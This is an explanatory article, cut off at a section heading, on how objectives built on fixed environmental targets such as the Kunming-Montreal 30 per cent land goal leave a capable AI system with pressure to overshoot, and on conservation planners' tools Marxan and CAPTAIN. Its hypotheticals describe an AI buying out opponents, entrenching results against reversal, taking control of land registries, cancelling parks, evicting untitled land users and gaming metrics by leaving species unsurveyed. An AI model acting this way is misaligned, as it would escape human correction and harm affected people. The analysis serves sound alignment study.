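# Optimization pressure that remains when a capable AI system pursues a fixed environmental target

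## Environmental targets with a fixed threshold, and what it means to optimize for one

A threshold target is a goal that counts as met once a measured quantity reaches a stated level. Environmental policy contains many of them, such as protecting a share of land by a given year, halving a pollutant, or raising a sum of money. One of the best known is the pledge to conserve at least 30 per cent of the world's land by 2030. It is one of 23 targets in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. The parties to a United Nations treaty agreed on this framework in December 2022 as a plan to halt and reverse the loss of species and ecosystems.

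Suppose someone gives a very capable AI system this target as its only instruction: bring the conserved share of the world's land to 30 per cent. The system can plan over years, negotiate, buy land, draft laws for ministers to sign and commission satellite surveys. The share was 17 per cent when governments adopted the framework, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP15* (2022), a press release from the same day, so the system has plenty to do at first. It is less obvious what it would still have reason to do at 29 per cent, at 30, or at 30 with some risk of slipping back. The target looks safer than an instruction to "protect as much nature as possible" because it appears to have an end point, whereas there is always another hectare to protect.

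In this hypothetical case, the numerical target is the only goal. In practice, governments pursue such targets alongside growing food, winning elections and balancing budgets.

### Maximizers, satisficers and the pressure that remains

Optimization pressure is how strongly a system searches for and selects plans that score better on its objective. A planner who picks the better of two proposals applies a little, while a system that generates a million proposals, tests each against a detailed model of the world and keeps only the best applies far more.

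To see what the pressure acts on, give the land target the simplest possible score: one if the conserved share is at least 30 per cent at the end of 2030, zero if it is not. (Other wordings of the instruction give other scores.) No plan is certain to work, so the system has to compare expected scores, and with a score of one or zero the expected score of a plan is just its probability of success:

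E[score] = 1 × P(share ≥ 30%) + 0 × P(share < 30%) = P(share ≥ 30%)

The numbers in these three example plans are invented. A bare plan designates just enough land and has an 80 per cent chance of success. A padded plan designates 33 per cent, so it can still meet the target if a few parks are cancelled, and has a 97 per cent chance. A fortified plan designates 40 per cent, buys out the most likely opponents and runs its own monitoring, and has a 99.5 per cent chance.

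A maximizer picks the plan with the highest expected score, so it picks the fortified plan even though the padded plan would very probably have sufficed. If effects on farmers are not part of the score, it would drop the fortified plan for any plan that offered 99.6 per cent, regardless of what that plan did to farmers. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set level. If that level is 95 per cent, the padded plan and the fortified plan both pass, and the rule does not determine which one the system carries out.

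Residual optimization pressure is the pressure that remains once the target is met or the system expects to meet it. In the example, this pressure moves the maximizer from the padded plan to the fortified one. It is easy to overlook because a world with 45 per cent of its land conserved scores no higher than a world with 30 per cent. But the maximizer's expected score still depends on the probability of meeting the target, and extra land is one of the things that can raise that probability.

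Several kinds of behaviour beyond the threshold look alike from outside and need separate names. A system that ends at 36 per cent has overshot, meaning that it ended above the stated level, whether or not it gained by doing so. If it aimed for 36 because its forecasts were uncertain, the extra six points are a margin. If it acquired a satellite company to check park boundaries, it acted on an instrumental incentive, which is a reason to want something because it helps reach the goal, not for its own sake. If it arranged for the parks' legal status to be nearly impossible to repeal, it practised entrenchment, which means making an achieved result hard for others to reverse or revise. A conservation charity might be praised for doing all of these things, so the difficulty with an AI system lies in how far it takes them and in what its score leaves out.

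### The Kunming-Montreal framework

The Convention on Biological Diversity is a treaty that opened for signature at the Rio de Janeiro Earth Summit in 1992. Its 196 parties include nearly every state in the world, though not the United States. They had set themselves global targets twice before Montreal, and the legal scholar Amos (2025) recounts the results in *A Critical Analysis of the Global Biodiversity Framework*. In 2002 the parties resolved to reduce the rate of biodiversity loss significantly by 2010, but they missed that target. In 2010 they agreed 20 more specific "Aichi targets" for 2020, and fully achieved none. One Aichi target was to protect 17 per cent of the world's land and inland waters. The land share stood at 17 per cent by the end of 2022, two years late, and the parties then raised the target to 30 per cent.

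The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the *Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022) on 19 December 2022. It sets four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030, which are meant as steps towards the goals. Goal A is to increase the area of natural ecosystems, end human-induced extinction of known threatened species, cut the extinction rate and risk of all species tenfold, and maintain genetic diversity. Goal B is to use biodiversity sustainably, and Goal C is to share the benefits from genetic resources fairly. Goal D covers the means, including progressively closing a finance gap of $700 billion a year. The world is off track to meet the 2030 targets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

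The framework is an annex to a decision of the treaty's parties, and *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law* classes such decisions as soft law, without binding force. The 30 per cent target applies to the planet as a whole, so no country has to conserve 30 per cent of its own territory; each contributes according to its "national circumstances, priorities and capabilities". According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's secretariat, all parties committed to setting national targets when they adopted the framework. They also report on progress at intervals, but the framework's text makes the review "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". *Actions on sustainable food production and consumption*, which predates the adoption, reports that the treaty had no sanctions or compliance committee and that nobody had ever used its dispute mechanism.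 Amos calls this arrangement "global target, national action" and thinks it invites free riding, because a state that does little still shares in whatever the others achieve.

Calling the 23 targets "jointly binding" on an AI system means that a plan succeeds only if it meets all 23 at the same time, not that the targets are enforceable law. A plan that conserves 30 per cent of land by driving people off it fails, because Target 22 requires their participation and respect for their rights over land. It is not obvious whether the targets are jointly feasible, that is, whether any plan can meet them all. The parties did intend the targets to work as a set. They describe the goals and targets as "integrated" and rely on the combined results of all 23 to lead towards the goals for 2050.

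### How the 23 targets are worded

Apart from dates, only seven of the framework's 23 targets contain a quantity to be reached. Two more have an end point of zero or close to it. The other 14 give a direction of change or a way of proceeding, without specifying a level at which the target is met.

| Type of wording | Target | What should hold by 2030 | Where it would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
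| Numerical floor | 2 | At least 30 per cent of degraded ecosystems under effective restoration | 100 per cent |
| Numerical floor | 3 | At least 30 per cent of land and inland waters, and of marine and coastal areas, effectively conserved and managed | 100 per cent |
| Numerical floor | 19 | At least $200 billion a year raised for biodiversity | Nowhere |
| Numerical reduction | 6 | Invasive alien species arriving and establishing themselves at a rate at least 50 per cent lower | No new arrivals |
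| Numerical reduction | 7 | Excess nutrients lost to the environment, and overall risk from pesticides and highly hazardous chemicals, each down by at least half | No excess, no risk |
| Numerical reduction | 18 | Subsidies and other incentives that harm biodiversity down by at least $500 billion a year | No harmful incentives |
| Near-zero or halting | 1 | Loss of areas of high biodiversity importance "close to zero" | Zero loss; "close" has no figure |
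| Near-zero or halting | 4 | Urgent action to halt human-induced extinction of known threatened species | No such extinctions |
| Direction | 12 | Significantly more, better and better-connected green and blue space in cities | No level given |
| Procedure | 14 | Full integration of biodiversity into policy, regulation and planning | No measure given |
| Procedure | 22 | Full and equitable participation in decisions by indigenous peoples and local communities, women, young people and persons with disabilities | No measure given |

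Every numerical floor and every numerical reduction in the table includes the words "at least", which makes these targets one-sided. A one-sided target sets only a floor or only a ceiling, whereas under a two-sided target, both too little and too much are failures. Conserving 60 or 95 per cent of the world's land meets Target 3 just as fully as conserving 30 per cent. The last column lists the limits that arithmetic imposes, most of which are far beyond the number the negotiators chose. Target 19 has no such limit, since one can always raise more money. The seventh target with a quantity, Target 16, is the closest to an exact value because it includes "halving global food waste" without "at least", although nobody would call a cut of 60 per cent a failure.

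The lack of an upper limit hardly matters for governments, because land is expensive and contested, and a state that conserved 60 per cent of its territory would have chosen to. The full text of Target 3 also contains restraints that the slogan leaves out. Most of its hundred-plus words qualify the number. The conserved areas should be ecologically representative, well connected and equitably governed, and the rights of indigenous peoples and local communities must be respected, including over their traditional territories. Target 7 has a clause on food security and livelihoods, and under Target 18, subsidy reform should be proportionate and just. None of these clauses sets an upper limit, but each rules out some ways of reaching the target, and a system told only to reach 30 per cent would have none of these restraints.

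Even the clearer targets use terms that leave room for interpretation. Amos counts Target 2 among the strongest in the framework, yet he observes that "degraded" could describe almost any ecosystem still in existence, and that the wording lets states restore places with no competing economic use instead of places that matter for biodiversity. Target 4 leaves similar room by covering only "known" species, a limit that Amos criticizes in Goal A because many undiscovered species are also at risk. An AI system scored on known threatened species would do slightly better by leaving an unexplored forest unsurveyed, because each newly described species adds a possible extinction that would count against it.

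Phang, Failler and Bridgewater (2020) argued in *Addressing the implementation challenge of the global biodiversity framework*, while the framework's text was still under discussion, that it should drop numerical targets and pursue positive trends, an approach they called "vectors of change". They were writing about national implementation after a decade of missed targets, and their argument is persuasive for governments because countries get credit for improving even when a distant number is out of reach. But an optimizer told to pursue a trend has no point at which its work is finished. Target 12 already has this form, since it asks for "significantly" more urban green space without saying how much. If the designers don't supply a number, the system will have to choose one itself or treat more as always better.

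Goal A is to increase the area of natural ecosystems "substantially" by 2050, but the figures and baseline for that increase were dropped during negotiation. Amos reports that the negotiators' last draft had included increases of 5 per cent by 2030 and either 15 or 20 per cent by 2050, with "a natural state" as the baseline.

### Whether "nature positive" has an end point

Campaigners and companies often summarize the whole framework as "nature positive". Neither the phrase nor the 2020 baseline that usually comes with it appears in the framework. The phrase's main custodian is the Nature Positive Initiative, a coalition that 27 conservation, business and finance organizations launched in September 2023. The coalition's *What is Nature Positive* defines the goal in two stages: by 2030 the world should stop the loss of nature and start to reverse it, measured against 2020, and by 2050 nature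 should have made a "full recovery". It also gives a simpler version, in which the world should have more nature by 2030 than it had in 2020, and "continued recovery" after that.

Is this a bounded goal? Write N(t) for whatever index of nature one settles on. Halting loss has a definite end point, the moment when N stops falling. But if N falls from 2020 until 2027 and then holds steady, loss has halted and the world still has less nature than in 2020. The 2030 condition is therefore the stricter one:

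N(2030) > N(2020)

This is also a threshold, and an oddly weak one, because once the losses are recovered, even a tiny further gain satisfies it. A system with only this target would be in much the same position as one told to reach 30 per cent.

The later parts of the definition set no fixed threshold. "Full recovery" would be an end point if the definition specified the state to recover to, but it names none, and the forests of 1950, of 1500 and of the last interglacial period were very different. The Nature Positive Initiative's *Nature Positive Forum description* (2024) gives an even looser goal, to "set the path for full recovery of nature by 2050", which the world could meet without reaching full recovery. "Continued recovery" is a direction with no stated end. *Nature-Positive for Industrial Facilities*, a review of how researchers and companies use the term, finds that in its strongest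 sense it works as a directional goal, and reports warnings that it becomes analytically weak when nobody specifies the scale, the baseline or the standard of evidence. Whether "nature positive" is bounded therefore depends on which clause a designer writes into the objective. The 2030 comparison is bounded, but reversal and recovery are not until someone chooses a reference state.

The baseline matters as much as the end point. According to the University of Oxford's page on the subject, recovery must be measured in absolute terms, not relative to a forecast of continued decline. Suppose an index stands at 100 and forecasters expect it to fall to 80. A project that leaves it at 85 beats the forecast by five points, but the index has still fallen by fifteen. Scoring against the forecast would let a system succeed while nature declined, and the system would benefit from a more pessimistic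 forecast.

A fixed target may also allow gains in one place to offset losses in another. *A nature-positive future with biological invasions* accepts that some losses are inevitable and requires that gains more than compensate for them "in net terms", while still seeking to prevent losses that are ecologically irreplaceable or socially unacceptable. Without that exception, N is a single sum, and a system may drain a marsh whenever it can plant enough forest to make up for the loss in N.

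### Policy targets and ecological thresholds

Ecologists use "threshold" differently, to mean the point at which an ecosystem changes state. The standard example is a shallow lake. Fertilizer washes in from the surrounding farms for years while the water stays clear. Past some concentration, algae cloud the water, the plants on the bottom die from lack of light, and the sediment they held in place comes loose. The lake then stays murky, and reducing the fertilizer to its level just before the change is often not enough to clear it.

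Thirty per cent is not such a point, because a world with 29.9 per cent of its land conserved is ecologically almost the same as one with 30.1. Which land is conserved matters far more than that difference. Amos reports a common criticism that the levels of global targets can be arbitrary and often owe more to political feasibility than to what would solve the problem. This is not a serious fault in a target meant to get 196 parties to agree on a direction. But the one-or-zero score makes the value of conserved land jump at 30 per cent, with no matching ecological change. An optimizer near the threshold would put nearly all its effort into the last fraction of a percentage point, and would have no reason to prefer a species-rich hectare to a cheap one.

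Target 7 contains both kinds of threshold in one sentence. It aims to reduce pollution to levels "not harmful to biodiversity", which is an ecological condition, and to cut nutrients by at least half, which is a policy number. Halving nutrients may be far more than one lake needs to stay clear, yet leave another above the concentration at which algae take over. In the second lake, a system scored only on the cut would be counted as successful even though the water was full of algae.

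## What different wordings of the target reward after it is reached

"Reach 30 per cent" does not specify how to score a plan with an uncertain outcome, so a system cannot optimize it until it is turned into an objective. There are at least six reasonable ways to do this. One is the earlier score of one or zero, which is objective (c) below. The other five can lead to different choices between the same plans, and they differ in how they treat land above 30 per cent.

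Let x be the conserved share of the world's land at the end of 2030, in per cent. E[x] is the average of x over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the system has three plans to choose from, again with invented numbers:

- Plan A conserves 30 per cent for certain and costs 100.
- Plan B conserves either nothing or 60 per cent, with equal probability, and costs 60.
- Plan C conserves 34 per cent with probability 0.95 and 28 per cent with probability 0.05, and costs 90.

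The table gives each plan's result under each objective. The expression min(x, 30) equals x when x is 30 or less, and 30 when x is higher.

| Objective | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Land above 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Accept any plan with E[x] ≥ 30 | 30, passes | 30, passes | 33.7, passes | Ignored once the average reaches 30, but can offset shortfalls in other outcomes |
| (b) Maximize E[min(x, 30)] | 30, best | 15 | 29.9 | Ignored |
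| (c) Maximize P(x ≥ 30) | 1, best | 0.5 | 0.95 | Ignored |
| (d) Minimize cost, subject to P(x ≥ 30) ≥ 0.95 | Cost 100 | Excluded | Cost 90, best | Ignored |
| (e) Minimize E[(x − 30)²] | 0, best | 900 | 15.4 | Penalized |
| (f) Make E[x] exactly 30 | 30, passes | 30, passes | 33.7, fails | Penalized if it lifts the average above 30 |

### Averages, caps and probabilities

Plan B has equal chances of failing totally and of achieving twice the required amount, yet it passes the test in (a). Its average is 30 because the 30 surplus points in the good outcome cancel the 30 missing points in the bad one. This kind of trade is limited for land, since nobody can conserve more than 100 per cent, but not for money. A one-in-a-thousand chance of raising $200 trillion would average out at the $200 billion a year in Target 19.

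A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) made the same point with paperclips. An agent that needs an expected total of nine paperclips would accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹, because the expected total is ten. The commenter found it more intuitive to cap each outcome before averaging, as objective (b) does. Plan B then scores only 15, because its good outcome counts as 30 and its bad outcome as zero.

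Objectives (b) and (c) rank the three plans in the same order, but they can rank plans differently when the target is hard to reach. Suppose only two plans are left, one certain to conserve 29 per cent and the other with a 10 per cent chance of conserving 30 and a 90 per cent chance of conserving nothing. The capped average is 29 for the safe plan and 3 for the gamble. The probability of success is zero for the safe plan and 0.1 for the gamble, so a system that maximized the probability of success would give up the certain conservation of 29 per cent of the world's land for a 10 per cent chance of conserving one percentage point more.

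Neither objective rewards land above 30 per cent, so a system with Plan A would gain nothing by adding more. With Plan C, extra land could still protect against the 5 per cent chance of ending at 28, as in the earlier padded plan.

### Objectives that penalize overshoot

The squared distance in (e) makes the target two-sided. A plan certain to end at 34 per cent scores 16, and so does a plan certain to end at 26, so four points of surplus are as bad as four points of shortfall. The score splits into two parts:

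E[(x − 30)²] = (E[x] − 30)² + Var(x)

The first part measures how far the average lies from 30. The second, the variance, measures how widely the outcomes spread around their average. For Plan C the two parts are 13.69 and 1.71, which add up to 15.4. Plan B has an average of exactly 30, so its whole score of 900 comes from the variance.

A system that minimizes this score gains nothing from a margin above 30 per cent, so the remaining optimization pressure goes toward precision. Even with the average at 30, the system can reduce the variance by monitoring land more closely or by restricting what farmers, companies and ministries can do with it. If a government created a large park on its own initiative and pushed the share to 32 per cent, the system would score better by getting two percentage points' worth of parks cancelled elsewhere. The negotiators clearly did not want that, since they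 wrote "at least" into Target 3.

Objective (f) treats 30 as an aspiration, a value the system is built to hit in expectation rather than a quantity to maximize. Researchers have designed decision algorithms for aspirations. In the example, Plan C fails the test although it would meet the land target 19 times out of 20, while Plan B passes although it would meet it half the time. The system has no reason to seek more land, since a plan that averages 33.7 per cent is unacceptable, and no reason to reduce the spread, since only the average counts.

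### Undefined behaviour among acceptable plans

Objective (a) accepts all three plans and gives no reason to choose among them. Objective (f) likewise gives no reason to choose between Plans A and B. We can predict a maximizer's choice from the plans' scores alone, unless two plans tie for first place. To predict the choice of a system with an acceptance test, we also need to know how it searches, in what order it considers plans, and what it does when several pass. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that exact ties would be rare for a maximizer in the real world and much more common for a satisficer.

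The range of acceptable plans is very wide. One plan might fund ordinary national parks until the expected share reaches 30 per cent. Another might first take control of every land registry in the world, then fund the same parks. Both pass the test. A system that began with existing government proposals and stopped at the first acceptable one would probably choose something unremarkable. If it instead drew plans at random from everything it was able to do, it could choose almost any acceptable plan.

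This problem differs from that of a system that maximizes x, which would take ten extra points of land whenever it could get them. Under (a), those ten points add nothing to the score once the average has reached 30, and if the system ends at 45 per cent, it does so because the plan it happened to pick ended there. Capping the score can stop a maximizer from seeking more land, but an acceptance test already gives no reward for extra land, so the designer has to add the restraint that the word "enough" seemed to imply.

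Armstrong came to see undefined behaviour as the real problem with satisficers, and *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) lists several ways of deliberately adding restraint. One is to have the system build a measure of optimization power and keep its own score low. Another is to give it imaginary destructive powers that would take no effort to use, and check whether it would use them.

A simpler addition is a tie-breaker, such as taking the cheapest acceptable plan. With this tie-breaker, objective (a) selects Plan B, the coin toss, because it costs only 60. The system now behaves predictably, but it chooses among acceptable plans by cost alone.

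### When cost becomes the objective

Objective (d) also selects by cost, but only among plans with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. This rules out Plan B, and the system chooses Plan C, which costs 90, over Plan A, which costs 100. The most likely result is that the world conserves 34 per cent of its land, although the objective does not reward the extra four percentage points. If another plan cost 89 and was certain to end at exactly 30 per cent, the system would choose that plan instead.

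If the designer required a probability of 96 per cent, the system would have to choose Plan A, and at 50 per cent it would choose Plan B. If no plan reached the required probability, the objective would not identify any plan, and the designer would need a separate rule for that case.

Once a plan satisfies the constraint, the system optimizes only for lower cost, so the definition of cost matters as much as the target. If cost means the money the system pays out, land whose users hold no legal title counts as cheap, because the system can have them evicted without compensation.

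Conservation planners know a version of this task as the minimum-set problem. They divide a region into sites. Each site i has a cost cᵢ and contains an amount aᵢⱼ of each species or habitat j. The task is to find the cheapest set of sites that contains at least a target amount Tⱼ of every species or habitat:

minimize Σᵢ cᵢyᵢ, subject to Σᵢ aᵢⱼyᵢ ≥ Tⱼ for every j

Here yᵢ is one if the plan includes site i and zero otherwise. The usual version has no probabilities, so it corresponds to objective (d) without uncertainty and with many targets instead of one.

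The most widely used program for the problem is Marxan, which Ian Ball and Hugh Possingham developed at the University of Queensland. Marxan turns the strict constraints into penalties and searches for the set of sites with the lowest total score. *Integrated conservation of linear heritage landscapes from a biocultural diversity perspective*, which applies the program to 14,760 grid squares along an ancient trail in China, gives the score as a sum of three terms:

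score = site costs + (boundary weight × boundary length) + Σⱼ (penalty weightⱼ × penaltyⱼ)

The boundary term favours compact reserves over scattered ones. The penalty for a habitat applies only if the plan misses that habitat's target, and *Dynamic minimum set problem for reserve design* defines this penalty as the minimum additional cost of reaching the target. No term depends on how far a plan exceeds a target. The search method is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a plan and accepts some that make it worse early on to avoid getting stuck. *Multi-scale multi-level marine spatial planning* explains that each run produces a near-optimal plan, but not necessarily the best one.

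In an invented example, a region needs to protect 10 square kilometres of marsh and 10 of forest. One site contains exactly 10 of marsh and costs 5, another contains exactly 10 of forest and costs 5, and a large mixed site contains 12 of marsh and 25 of forest and costs 8. With penalty weights of 2 and no boundary term, the mixed site is the best choice. It overshoots the forest target by 15 square kilometres because the extra forest is part of the cheapest purchase that meets both targets. If the mixed site cost 11, the two exact sites would be the better choice, and there would be no overshoot.

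The penalty weights also have to be high enough. If they were one half instead of 2, a plan that protected nothing would score 5, better than any other plan, because missing both targets would add less to the score than buying land.

*Conservation planning under uncertainty in urban development and vegetation dynamics* used the area of each site as its cost, so its version of Marxan searched for the smallest total area that met the targets. Under this definition, every unnecessary hectare makes the score worse. A designer who wants a cost minimizer to stay near 30 per cent could define cost the same way, but the score would then not favor good land over bad, or cheap land over expensive.

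### Where governments put protected areas

Marxan users usually set a separate target for each species or habitat. A single target of protecting 17 or 30 per cent of land does not distinguish between kinds of land, so the cheapest way to reach it is to protect places that few people want for anything else. Governments have long tended to do this, for political as well as financial reasons. Their record shows what happens to an area target when those pursuing it try to avoid cost and conflict, though it is not evidence about AI systems.

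In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) used 2007 data on protected areas in 147 countries to estimate, for each country, how the features of a square kilometre affected its chance of being protected. Distance from roads had a significant effect in 134 countries, and in 108 of them land further from roads was more likely to be protected. The corresponding figures were 107 of 132 for steeper land, 107 of 140 for land further from cities and 88 of 140 for higher land. Land less suitable for agriculture was more likely to be protected in 76 of 132 countries, a majority small enough to be due to chance. In 80 of 130 countries, land in the ecosystems with the most species was less likely to be protected.

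The strictest categories of protected area were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than the others. Joppa and Pfaff point out that this makes parks look more effective than they are. A forest on a steep slope far from any road may survive with or without a park, so comparing it with unprotected forest near a town counts the effect of the terrain as an effect of the park.

These data predate the 2010 Aichi targets, so the 17 per cent land target cannot have caused the pattern. That target also included protecting places of "importance for biodiversity" and making coverage ecologically representative, but it set no number for either.

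Venter, Fuller and colleagues (2014), in *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity*, calculated what the cheapest way of meeting the target would achieve. They gave the planning software Marxan range maps for 4,118 threatened birds, mammals and amphibians, along with an estimate of the farm income that would be lost by protecting each area. They counted a species as adequately covered if protected areas included enough of its range, from 10 per cent for the most widespread species to all of it for those with the smallest ranges. At the time, 603 species met that standard. Every plan had to protect 17 per cent of each country's land, or a different share if the country had proposed one.

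| What the plan had to achieve | Land protected | Farm income forgone per year | Additional species adequately covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| National area targets only | 18.2% | $4.9 billion | 249 |
| Area targets, plus 17 per cent of every ecoregion | 20.2% | $24.8 billion | 264 |
| Area targets, with some weight on threatened species | 19.4% | $7.4 billion | 1,245 |
| Area targets, plus adequate coverage of every threatened species | 20.2% | $42.5 billion | 3,515 |

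The first plan exceeded 17 per cent because some countries had already protected more than that, including Greenland, at 41 per cent of its land. The third plan cost 50 per cent more than the first and covered five times as many additional species. Most conservationists would consider that well worth the money, but a system that minimized cost subject only to the area targets would reject the plan. When Venter and colleagues raised the national targets to as much as 30 per cent, costs rose steeply without covering threatened species cost-effectively.

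The land that governments protected did little for threatened species either. In *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations* (2018), Venter, Magrach and colleagues compared protected areas from before 2004 with those added between 2004 and 2014. Both groups tended to lie outside good farmland, and neither was concentrated in places with many threatened vertebrates. The expansion brought 85 threatened species into protected areas for the first time. Targeting unprotected species could have brought in 3,086 with the same area of land, or 2,553 at the same cost. Most of that decade came before the Aichi targets, so the comparison shows that the earlier pattern continued but does not isolate the effect of the 17 per cent target.

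The Aichi targets also called for protecting 10 per cent of coastal and marine areas. In *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea* (2015), Devillers, Pressey and colleagues found a similar bias in marine reserves. Ten reserves, some not yet final, accounted for more than 53 per cent of the world's protected sea area, and most were in remote waters. Before protection, fishing boats caught between 0.008 and 0.171 tonnes per square kilometre a year in the reserves that had data, compared with a world average of 0.278.

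Australia's marine reserves covered more than a third of its waters, far above the 10 per cent target and the largest national coverage in the world at the time. But in the years before the newest reserves were created, catches had been 5.6 to 13.9 times lower inside their future boundaries than in the waters left open to fishing. Reserves that banned fishing altogether covered a median of only 2.3 per cent of each bioregion on the continental shelf, where fishing and drilling were most intense, compared with 16.4 per cent in the bioregions beyond it. Australia had exceeded the target for area with almost no change in how people used the sea. Devillers and colleagues grant that remote reserves may protect wilderness from future exploitation, but think they do little against present threats.

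They contrast this with the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. In 2004, its planners raised the share of the park closed to fishing from 4.6 to 33.3 per cent, and the new zones had to include at least 20 per cent of each of 70 bioregions. These separate minimums stopped the planners from putting all the closures in the least productive water, but they still tried to minimize the cost to fishing within each bioregion. The new zones closed only 4.8 per cent of the area that trawlers had fished in 2003, and 0.82 per cent of the area they had fished more than once. The more detailed targets therefore left less room to choose areas that mattered little to fishing, but did not remove the pressure to choose them.

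Publicizing the problem has had a limited effect. Devillers, Pressey and colleagues (2020) found in *Residual marine protected areas five years on* that scientists had widely taken up their criticism, but that it had probably changed conservation practice less. Sharma (2025) reports that protected areas are still widely criticized for occupying marginal land, with the 30 per cent target now in force. Target 3 again includes the phrase "ecologically representative" without a figure. A cost-minimizing system bound by this phrase would have an incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation.

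### CAPTAIN and its successors

CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence) reverses the minimum-set problem by fixing the budget and maximizing what the money achieves. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, built it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to receive more. CAPTAIN is a narrow program that only chooses land, so it cannot negotiate or acquire anything else.

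The program learns in a simulated landscape where species reproduce, spread and die while human disturbance grows and the climate changes. At each step it receives survey data, and a neural network assigns every unit of land a probability of being selected. The program then protects a unit if the budget allows, which reduces disturbance there. The standard reward is the total value of the species that survive to the end of the simulation. During training, the researchers repeatedly made small random changes to the network, ran a full simulation with each altered version, and shifted the network towards the changes that earned more reward.

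This objective has no threshold, so another surviving species always improves the score, and the program stops protecting land only when it runs out of money or time. In 250 simulations, CAPTAIN protected on average 26 per cent more species than random placement with a full survey at every step, and 20 per cent more with only one survey at the start.

Silvestro and colleagues also trained a version whose reward was the amount of protected area. It bought the cheapest cells and protected 27.6 per cent more cells than random placement did, but species losses were 13.6 per cent higher on average. The difference in losses was not statistically significant because results varied widely between simulations. The extra protected area produced no detectable benefit for species because the reward did not depend on them.

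In the main comparison, CAPTAIN did better than Marxan in 64 per cent of simulations when both programs had to place all reserves at once, and in 77.2 per cent when they could add reserves one at a time and CAPTAIN received new surveys. On average, it improved on Marxan's species loss by 9.2 per cent in the first case and 18.5 per cent in the second. Marxan's default task is to meet targets at the lowest cost, but the researchers gave it a fixed budget so that the two programs could be compared. The results therefore support using CAPTAIN to spend a fixed budget, but the comparison did not test which program would meet a fixed target at lower cost.

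A test with real data did include a threshold. The researchers asked both programs to protect at least 10 per cent of the range of each of 1,517 tree species that grow only in Madagascar, with a budget that could buy at most 10 per cent of the land units. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68 per cent of runs, and Marxan in no more than 2 per cent. CAPTAIN's plans protected a median of 22 per cent of a species' range, more than double the target, compared with 14 per cent for Marxan. Much of this excess probably arose because land chosen for one tree species also contains many others, as with the surplus forest in the marsh example.

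A later version removes the choice of area altogether. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, had CAPTAIN restore 100 cells in each of 30 steps, which came to about 30 per cent of the simulated land, in imitation of the Kunming-Montreal target. The program could neither fall short of that figure nor exceed it. All the optimization went into choosing the cells, according to a weighted sum of three rewards:

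R = w₁ × carbon stored + w₂ × benefit to threatened species + w₃ × savings on cost

The researchers trained five versions, giving cost a weight of 0.5 in each and dividing another 0.5 differently between carbon and species. Extinction risk fell for 30 per cent of species when species had no weight, and for 71 to 76 per cent in the four versions where they had some, even when it was only 0.1. The gain in carbon was 24 per cent when species had no weight and 11 per cent when carbon had none.

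All five versions restored the same area, so they would have scored equally on the 30 per cent target alone. The large differences between them came from the other terms in the reward. Simple selection rules, such as choosing the cells with the most threatened species per unit of cost, did substantially worse than the trained network. The researchers then applied the method to tree data from South America's Atlantic Forest, where it selected 4,800 of 16,376 cells, again close to 30 per cent.

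None of these rewards includes the preferences of the people who live on the land. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose adding a term for them. Residents would compare alternative plans or mark places such as sacred sites and hunting grounds, and the program would convert their answers into a reward. Because a plan can have a high average reward and still be terrible for one community, CAPTAIN would maximize the reward of whichever group a plan serves worst. The paper describes a design and reports no results from its use.

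## Exceeding the target to be sure of meeting it

Objectives (b), (c) and (d) give no credit for land above 30 per cent, but a system pursuing any of them may still aim higher because it does not control the result. Governments cancel parks, land purchases fall through, and surveyors may decide that a reserve on paper is not "effectively conserved". Under the one-or-zero score, such a setback can reduce the system's score from one to zero. If results are as likely to end below the aim as above it, a system that aims for exactly 30 per cent will fail half the time.

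### How large a margin

Suppose the final share x follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the aim. Let its standard deviation σ be 1.5 percentage points, so that about two thirds of results fall within 1.5 points of the aim. If the system aims for 30 + m, where m is the margin, its probability of success is

P(x ≥ 30) = Φ(m/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies above a point z standard deviations below its centre. To reach a chosen probability, the system finds the matching z and multiplies it by σ.

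| Probability of success | z | Aim if σ = 1.5 | Aim if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 95 per cent | 1.64 | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| 99.9 per cent | 3.09 | 34.6 | 32.3 |
| All but one in a million | 4.75 | 37.1 | 33.6 |

Under objective (d), the probability the designer requires determines the margin. A system that must be 95 per cent sure of meeting the target aims for 32.5 per cent of the world's land and has no reason to go higher, since more land would only cost more. One percentage point is roughly 1.5 million square kilometres, so moving from 95 per cent confidence to one failure in a million takes an additional area nearly as large as Australia.

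Objective (c) has no required level and no penalty for aiming higher. Raising the aim from 30 to 31 adds 25 percentage points to the probability of success. Going from 34 to 35 adds a third of a point, and going from 37 to 38 adds about 1.5 in a million. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so in this model the best aim is the highest one available.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates this with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's score has an upper limit, because a full cauldron can't become fuller. But if the broom maximizes its expected score and has buckets to spare, it will keep pouring even when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The wording of Target 3 leaves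 many similar doubts about meaning. If the system cannot tell whether a lightly managed forest counts as conserved, it can make more certain of meeting the target by conserving enough land to satisfy the strictest reading.

The model assumes that σ stays the same no matter how high the target is set. In practice, a plan to conserve 60 per cent of the world's land would provoke opposition that a plan for 33 per cent would not, and the probability of success might peak between the two. A maximizer would then have a reason to stop adding land, though it would also have a reason to weaken the opposition.

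### What a cost term changes

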